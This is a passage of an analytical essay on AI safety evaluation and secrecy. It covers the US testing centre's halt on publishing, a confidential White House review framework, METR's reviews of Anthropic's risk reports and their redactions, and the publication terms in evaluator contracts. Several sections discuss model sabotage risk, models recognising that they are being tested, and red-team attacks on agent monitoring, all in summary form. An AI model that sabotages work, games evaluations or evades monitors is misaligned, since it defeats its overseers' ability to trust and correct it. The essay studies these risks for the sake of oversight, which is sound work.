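The American centre also depends on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the centre and the British institute published joint tests of one model from each company. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it found to be behind American models in performance and security. The American government presumably welcomed that finding, so the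 report is weak evidence that the centre could publish findings the government disliked.

The centre then stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke, confirmed that the centre no longer published its research. Congress had begun asking in August why publication had stopped.

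The centre is also small, and its leadership has been unstable. According to the same story, it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now the centre's acting director.

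In the autumn, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary.

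The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former officials told it that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they are broadly consistent. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters reply that being close to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. They may well be right, since a tester that nobody in power listens to is not much use. The accounts of the move don't say that the White House has altered or muted any findings, but the centre no longer publishes, so outsiders would struggle to notice if it did. An informal arrangement makes this worse, because a request to keep somebody informed may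 leave hardly any record, whereas a formal transfer would leave an order that a court or committee could examine.

### An unpublished rulebook

CAISSI's tests feed into a wider system for reviewing models before release, and the public has not seen that system's rules. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the executive order behind it and from Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The complaint is a campaign group's filing in a freedom-of-information case and gives one side's account.

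Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It told agencies to do two things within 60 days:

1. *Set a threshold.* A classified process would decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, names the three agencies responsible as the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost a third of its staff under Trump.
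2. *Write a voluntary framework.* Developers who take part would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such a model before anyone else gets it. The framework would also provide for "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

The White House finished the framework by the start of August and did not classify it, but an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that several large technology companies travelled to Washington on 4 August to review a draft. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) found that smaller companies and those that release their models openly were generally left out.

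This is close to the reverse of second-order publicity. The government announced in the order that there would be a rule, but then kept the rule itself secret. The threshold could reasonably stay classified, since an attacker might learn from it which abilities the government fears most. It is harder to see how an attacker would use a list of participating companies or the procedure for choosing a trusted partner.

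In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that some portions might have to remain confidential, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and working details. They were worried about both public trust and competition. If only the largest developers know the rules, the framework could entrench them and make regulatory capture easier.

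White House officials also make the charge of capture, but against the push for regulation. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has repeatedly dismissed that push as an attempt by leading companies to lock in their advantage. That concern could justify having fewer rules, but it does little to justify showing the rules only to those companies.

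On 7 August, Protect Democracy, the group behind the lawsuit, requested the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the criteria for granting access. It deliberately left out the classified thresholds. It sued on 1 September, and the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The lawsuit has not yet produced the framework's rules.

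The framework is voluntary on paper, but the government has shown that it can restrict models without a company's consent. On 12 June, according to the complaint, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Some "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos 5 first, but the government did not disclose who they were or what criteria it used. It lifted the controls on 30 June. After this, a company may not feel very free to refuse a voluntary review. If the government has this much power over releases, Pettit's demand for stated reasons applies to it as much as to the companies.

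### The Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies next committed publicly to checking themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that some of the audits are external and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

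External auditors would be another set of cleared reviewers, and their value would depend on who picks them and who reads their reports. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". An auditor's warning to a board might help, but the Accord seems to give people outside the company no way to learn of it.

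### Does answering to voters make a difference?

The democratic case for government testers is stronger than the American centre's record might suggest. Unlike the virologist in the first example, an elected government has some claim to decide how much risk other people should live with. Voters can remove it, and the legislature controls its budget. Government testers can also use secret intelligence about who might misuse a model, and private evaluators seldom see that intelligence.

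Government testers also don't depend on developers for money, because taxpayers pay their salaries. Olson found that many in the industry distrust private safety organisations because they employ former staff of the leading developers, accept free use of those developers' models or take money from funders focused on existential risk. Government testers may still hope for jobs at the companies whose models they test.

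Elections work as a check only if voters know what they are judging. If a tester finds that a model is dangerous, but the minister ignores the finding and nobody publishes it, voters can't hold the minister responsible. The democratic argument therefore depends on publication. It has some force for the British institute but, at the moment, little for CAISI.

Pettit would see a further problem, because ministers have a stake in the results of AI tests, much as politicians have a stake in where electoral boundaries are drawn. Ministers compete for investment, want their country's companies to lead, and may have publicly praised a model's developer shortly before the test results arrive.

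Ministers have already changed what the testers work on. When the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Elected ministers are entitled to set such priorities, and they did so openly. But no finding about the models prompted the change, and it left the people who care most about discrimination without a government tester. Changes in the United States have gone much further, affecting the centre's leadership, whom it reports to and whether it publishes.

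Government testers also depend on companies for access to future models, which gives them a reason to be gentle about current ones. The British evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic evidently did not cut the institute off after the July incident, since the institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. But a company under less scrutiny, or with a worse result to hide, might refuse access, and no law would prevent it.

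Legislation could reduce both kinds of dependence. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would write the American centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a wider AI bill, was also before the House (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A place in law would make the centre harder to abolish, but a duty to publish its findings and a director whom ministers could not dismiss at will would probably do more for its independence.

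### What requests and committees can reach

Because these testers are public bodies, outsiders have legal tools that they lack against a private evaluator. They usually have the best chance of obtaining what the testers wrote themselves. Under the British Freedom of Information Act, the exemption for confidential information covers only what the government obtained from others, and the main American exemption for trade secrets has a similar limit. So a company's internal test results are much better protected from disclosure than the government's own conclusions about the company's model, unless those conclusions would reveal what the company supplied.

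Other exemptions can still block disclosure. In Britain, anyone can request a document from the institute's department, which must normally answer within 20 working days. The department can refuse if disclosure would harm national security or someone's commercial interests, but under either exemption it must weigh the public interest in releasing the document. If it refuses, the requester can ask the independent Information Commissioner to examine what it withheld. The Commissioner, who has more power than the European Ombudsman, can order the document's release, although a minister can sometimes override the order.

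American law also lets anyone request government records. Agencies can withhold classified material and many internal drafts, but must release whatever they can reasonably separate from them. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, agencies no longer have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm before withholding company documents. They can generally withhold commercial information that a company keeps private and supplied under a promise of confidentiality. Companies that join a voluntary scheme can easily ask for that promise. If an agency refuses a request, the requester can sue, and a judge can read the documents in private.

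The centre's new reporting line could affect what the public can request under the freedom-of-information law. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page and the rules of the Office of Science and Technology Policy both provide for public requests, but the law does not cover the White House Office, a separate body that houses the president's closest staff. A CAISI finding that stays in the Commerce Department is open to a request, but advice that a White House aide bases on it may not be.

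Time is the other obstacle. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint that a new model goes through the secret review every few weeks or months, so documents released at the normal pace of litigation would describe decisions already made. It pointed out that OpenAI and two outside evaluators had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. Researchers working on that failure still could not tell whether the government's framework tested for it.

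Legislative committees can, in principle, find out more. In Britain, a House of Commons committee can call for papers and question ministers, but officials who appear before it speak on their minister's behalf. Individual members of Parliament (MPs) can also put written questions to the minister. A British nurse who thinks the danger threshold is too high could ask her MP to do this, and would probably get a reply, though it might not reveal much.

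Committees of the US Congress can subpoena documents, including classified ones and trade secrets. In August, a group of senators asked the administration to explain its policy within 30 days in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Separating the secret parts this way is sensible. The senators also called for a public framework in law.

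But a letter is only a request, and the majority party normally controls subpoenas. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, is in the minority. In October, she complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years or produced a single document, according to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint concerned the whole department and did not mention CAISSI. If the department can go that long without formally answering a senior member of the committee that oversees it, an ordinary citizen who asks about a test result has little reason to expect an answer.

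## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it repeatedly checked Anthropic's own assessments of how dangerous its models were. Like the government testers, METR needed the company's consent, but it had no government backing. With most of its reviews it published a *redaction statement*, a public note of what the company removed, why, and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. Outsiders can therefore see how the withheld evidence came to matter much more over this period.

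### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's first report in the series argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Examples include planting hidden flaws in code and corrupting the training data of future models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes fairly generous access. METR read the report with and without its redactions, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier safety tests. It also interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm an *assurance checklist* of assumptions that its verdict would depend on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

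METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems before publishing its report.

Anthropic had cut technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how those models differ. It marked each cut in the text and gave two reasons, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. METR thought the cuts were reasonable. The only cuts that affected its assessment were about how much more computation Anthropic had used for Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with METR, so readers at least knew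 what kind of evidence METR had relied on.

The main weakness of METR's process is that it would not withstand a developer that tried to game it, as METR warned when it published the review. METR worked from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied, so a company that lied, or just left out an unfavorable test, might well have received the same verdict.

### Five redactions in March 2026

The next review covered Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a draft of its stress-testing team's critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. The public version lacked five passages. METR judged these cuts by four criteria, which it had first used in the pilot:

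1. *Scope.* What sort of material did the company cut, and how much? Here it was five passages, each flagged in a footnote.
2. *Justification.* Does METR agree with the company's stated reasons? Anthropic attributed four cuts to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought the safety label should also have mentioned operational security.
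3. *Balance.* Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency? METR thought that publishing the passages would cost Anthropic something and teach the public little about the risk. But it added that Anthropic could have released part of one passage cheaply.
4. *Materiality.* Does the missing material bear on METR's disagreements with the report? METR said that it had little influence on its conclusions.

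This is a good redaction statement. A reader learns, for example, that four of the five cuts protected Anthropic's business and only one concerned public safety. But METR has no special authority on how to balance a company's interests against the public's, because that is a question of values.

METR applied the criteria only to the five passages. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence that was not in the report, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published it. Some of this information changed the review. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained privately why Opus 4.6 refused fewer tasks related to safety research. It downgraded another, about whether the training rewarded power-seeking, from significant to minor. Readers can see these changes but mostly can't judge whether they were justified.

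METR did pass on some unflattering details from the correspondence. Anthropic's automated scan for such incentives had failed on 4 per cent of training environments, though a basic human check of those environments eased METR's concern. An experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method, which made METR slightly more likely to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

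METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not do dangerous work unaided was a small survey of its own employees. Some of METR's confidence came from evidence that anyone could see. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

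### A sound conclusion on poor evidence

A staff survey was again a weak point in May 2026, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about this because too few people had taken part, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no", a mistake an outsider could hardly have caught from a published summary.

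If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. Summarising the review as "METR agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit this reliance on outside evidence, which is the most useful part of the review.

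METR published two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's report as METR first received it and one that accounted for planned corrections. It recommended the first to readers, as it had in March. This is sensible because if a company could fix every fault privately before the review appeared, the public would get a better report but would not learn how careful the company had been.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey, internal tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. A company can therefore withhold more from a report with no redactions than from one with several, because it doesn't have to redact evidence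 it never included.

METR also examined Anthropic in other ways during 2026. In March it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking parts of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In September it summarised its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of rogue AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its redaction statement, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

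### The August report and the "factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), which covered February to July. It set out a new threshold for the automation of AI R&D and included a section on the scope of its redactions. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, could have requested an external review but had not, as the writer Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

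METR reviewed two chapters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could redact any of the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, readers might never have known it existed.

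The chapter on automated R&D was more contentious. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research.

METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But it then wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's main measures. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two".

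Anthropic's public sentence fairly reported its best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected that the true figure was lower still. But the sentence was a flat denial that didn't show how close the figure was to 2. The omitted admission also seems to have contained no hazard or trade secret, because it revealed no method and hardly more about Anthropic's progress than the denial did.

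The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR's correction came out on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after Anthropic's report.

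### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On the same day, METR released a much larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

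Anthropic invited the reviewers as it prepared to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. It relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff told it, so any systematic error in those records could have affected its conclusions.

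METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence came from test scores. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR dated each Anthropic model by its release or, if the company never released it, by the day when most employees could use it. It then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was about 1.9 times the earlier one.

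The 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, such as different assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. It said the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later change look bigger than it was.

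A ratio of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, so the benchmark scores alone can't establish a doubling. Much of METR's confidence in its headline figure probably rests on evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz reads the assessment the same way.

The causes of the acceleration are even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence.

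Anthropic's public statement in August was only about the effect of AI, so these figures do not quite contradict it. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two could therefore depend on a percentage that METR presented as a guess.

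### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it told readers that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Eight months earlier, in March, redactions had hardly affected METR's conclusions.

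Anthropic said it removed the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. That reason might be about safety, since Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But a company that cared only about its lead over its rivals would remove the same passages. In March, Anthropic gave a reason for each cut, and METR said whether it agreed. In November, as Brinsa points out, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

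METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that the table and the notes in its text covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. These are what Thompson and Gutmann call shallow secrets, because readers know roughly what is missing and can ask for it.

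The withheld material also concerns the questions that matter most for the near future. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, governments have less time to prepare than they may think, but they can't read the analysis behind the finding.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. This gap was unrelated to redactions, and outsiders know about it because METR disclosed it.

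### What a sceptical reader could check

Suppose a statistician doubts METR's findings and wants to test them. How far she would get depends on the finding:

| Finding | What she can check | What she must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The scores of released models, and how far the ratio moves under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models |
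| Growth in computing power does not explain the change | Very little | Anthropic's internal records |
| AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration | Whether the published reasoning is plausible | The internal measures, and how METR weighed them |
| Nothing obvious will stop further acceleration within a year | Whether progress does speed up, once the year has passed | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |
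| Anthropic's wording in August was less informative than it could have been | The public wording, and the private sentence that METR disclosed | The figures behind the 1.97 |

The statistician would have difficulty checking even the measurement of test scores. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and no other change in the pace. A lasting acceleration looks likely only when the unreleased models are included. So she could repeat the calculation with public data, get a different answer, and be unable to tell whether METR was wrong.

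She might consider motives instead, though they conflict. Investors might welcome the news that a company about to sell shares is improving its products twice as fast as before. But the finding was awkward for a chief executive who had just called for a slower pace, and for a company that had played down the speed-up in August. METR has its own reasons for caution. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and it disclosed that a member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

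### Correcting the record and taking METR's word

The "factor of 2" is a strong example for supporters of cleared review. Anthropic was more confident in public than in private, and a reviewer who had read both versions said so. Public debate alone could not have revealed the difference, because nobody outside knew that a second wording existed. METR also published its doubts about the threshold under its own name, although Anthropic could redact any non-public information METR had used.

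Critics who accept all this can still object that the public is merely taking METR's word instead of Anthropic's. METR largely concedes the point. In a passage Brinsa quotes, it wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The objection has more force because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it. If the redacted files had contained one decisive number, a single honest reader would have been enough to check it. But when the few experts with full access are unsure what the evidence means, other experts might well notice something they missed.

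The two views fit different cases. For the August wording, METR could show readers enough of the private text to judge the correction themselves. For the pace of progress in October, it mostly could not, so people who accept its estimate are trusting its competence and honesty. METR has earned some of that trust by publishing criticisms of Anthropic for a year, but that record doesn't help anyone find a mistake in this estimate.

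### Anthropic's response

Anthropic did not immediately comment when Chan and Huamani asked about the assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, then wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

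Anthropic has not released the missing evidence. Mowshowitz argued that Congress should want to see the full report and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November and asked about the basis for the redactions.

Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied to the committee a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). The stated reason was again that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter did not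 offer committee members a confidential reading, although Commons committees can take evidence in private and their members do not run competing AI developers.

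## Contracts that decide what evaluators may publish

Anthropic could withhold most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment because METR had agreed to terms that allowed it. A private evaluator usually has no legal right to inspect an AI company, so it gets access by signing a contract, whose terms largely determine what the public will learn about a model.

### One finding, clause by clause

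Suppose the virologist from the first example returns to test a new model before its release. This time she is an *embedded evaluator*, an outside reviewer who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. She drafts this finding:

> In 14 of 40 attempts, the model gave usable help with a critical step in making a virus. The failures began after the company saved computing power by shortening the training that teaches the model to refuse. Company staff had known about the failures for three weeks.

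Her notes also record how she worded the requests, which is hazard information. The shortened training is a trade secret. The three weeks are neither hazard information nor a trade secret, though the company would no doubt prefer to keep them unpublished.

The evaluator had to sign a *non-disclosure agreement* before entering the building. It forbids her to share confidential information, and the definition of "confidential" can include her own results. If it does, she needs permission to publish any of them. She also can't show the transcripts to a statistician who could tell her whether 40 attempts are enough.

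A *prior review* clause lets the company read an evaluator's draft before she publishes it. This may well improve the draft. The company points out that she misread three transcripts, and she corrects her count from 14 to 11. But its staff also spend a week telling her that "usable help" is too strong. She settles for "some help", partly because she will need their cooperation next time.

If the contract requires *approval*, she can't publish until the company agrees in writing. The company can refuse, or it can offer to approve the report if she removes the sentence about the three weeks. She must then choose between publishing without that sentence and not publishing.

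A *redaction right* lets the company delete passages from the evaluator's report without stopping its publication. If the company may delete only hazard information, the report loses little more than the wording of her requests, but if it may delete anything non-public, it could also remove any mention of the shortened training and even the number 11.

A *delay* clause lets the company hold the report back, for example to repair weak safeguards before attackers learn about them. The EU's Code of Practice normally caps such delays at 30 business days for tests after release. If a report on a pre-release test were delayed that long, people might not read its warning until the model was already in use. The company could then truthfully reply that it had since updated the model.

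By this stage the public version might include only the statement that "the model gave some help with biological tasks in a minority of attempts". That is true, and it sounds mildly reassuring. If she has the right to say that something was cut, she can add that the company removed the cause of the failures on commercial grounds and that her conclusion depends on that cause. Otherwise, readers have no reason to suspect that she found one.

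The company may also *bar her from working for a rival* during the job or for some time afterwards. This protects a real secret, because she would still know the training method if she joined another laboratory. But it also stops her from making the same 40 requests of a rival's model, which might have helped with only one, so readers can't tell whether helping with 11 is unusually bad.

Finally, the company may be free to *end her access*. If it does so after reading the draft, she can still publish whatever the other clauses allow, but she can't check whether the repaired safeguards work. An evaluator who knows this could happen may soften a report without anyone asking her to.

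### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Publishing them was a step towards second-order publicity, in which the rules about secrecy are themselves public. One excerpt makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester who signed it could not have released them.

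The testers sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their work for non-commercial research and publication, but they must not disclose confidential information, and OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI said it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract does not limit it to those grounds, so the contract's terms would let it refuse for any reason.

OpenAI defines confidential information to include its unreleased models, their output, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public doesn't have it when the tester wants to publish, and each version counts separately. Suppose the virologist had tested an OpenAI model under these terms. If OpenAI released the version she tested, her result would no longer be confidential on this ground, though she would still need approval to publish. If OpenAI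 kept the model for internal use because it was too dangerous to release, her result would stay confidential.

Some of the most informative tests use a *helpful-only* model, a version that answers any request. OpenAI gives such versions to certain testers but does not normally release them, so the test results could remain confidential even after the ordinary version is on sale.

Another excerpt has looser terms. The duty of secrecy ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers may publish results from the publicly available version of a model without approval. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, if they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts use different names for the tester ("Supplier" in one, "Researcher" in another),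 so they probably come from different agreements, and a tester bound by the stricter one may not have these freedoms.

OpenAI has approved publications by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, so the approval clause doesn't block all publications. Outsiders can't tell what, if anything, it has blocked.

OpenAI told the public more about another kind of review. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside experts to criticise its method for estimating the worst misuse that modification could allow. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It did this voluntarily, and the disclosure apparently revealed nothing dangerous.

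### What changed when companies lost the veto

In early 2026, in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tried a contract that gave companies no right to approve the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each approved which of their non-public facts METR could use. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

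The pilot's terms still let companies keep some information from the public. A company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

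METR also acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it fought redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but nobody outside can review them, and METR would still have the same reasons for making them if the approval clause were removed.

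### The September pledges and the October talks

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He also said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

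Both phrases allow a lot of secrecy. A company could leave an evaluator's wording and conclusions unchanged but remove the facts that support them. Amodei's promise covered "key findings", which need not include the evidence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would provide embedded evaluators and acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

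On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous sources familiar with the talks. The sources said the companies feared embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. The two sides were discussing whether company employees should watch the embedded teams, and whether evaluators embedded at one laboratory could work at another at the same time.

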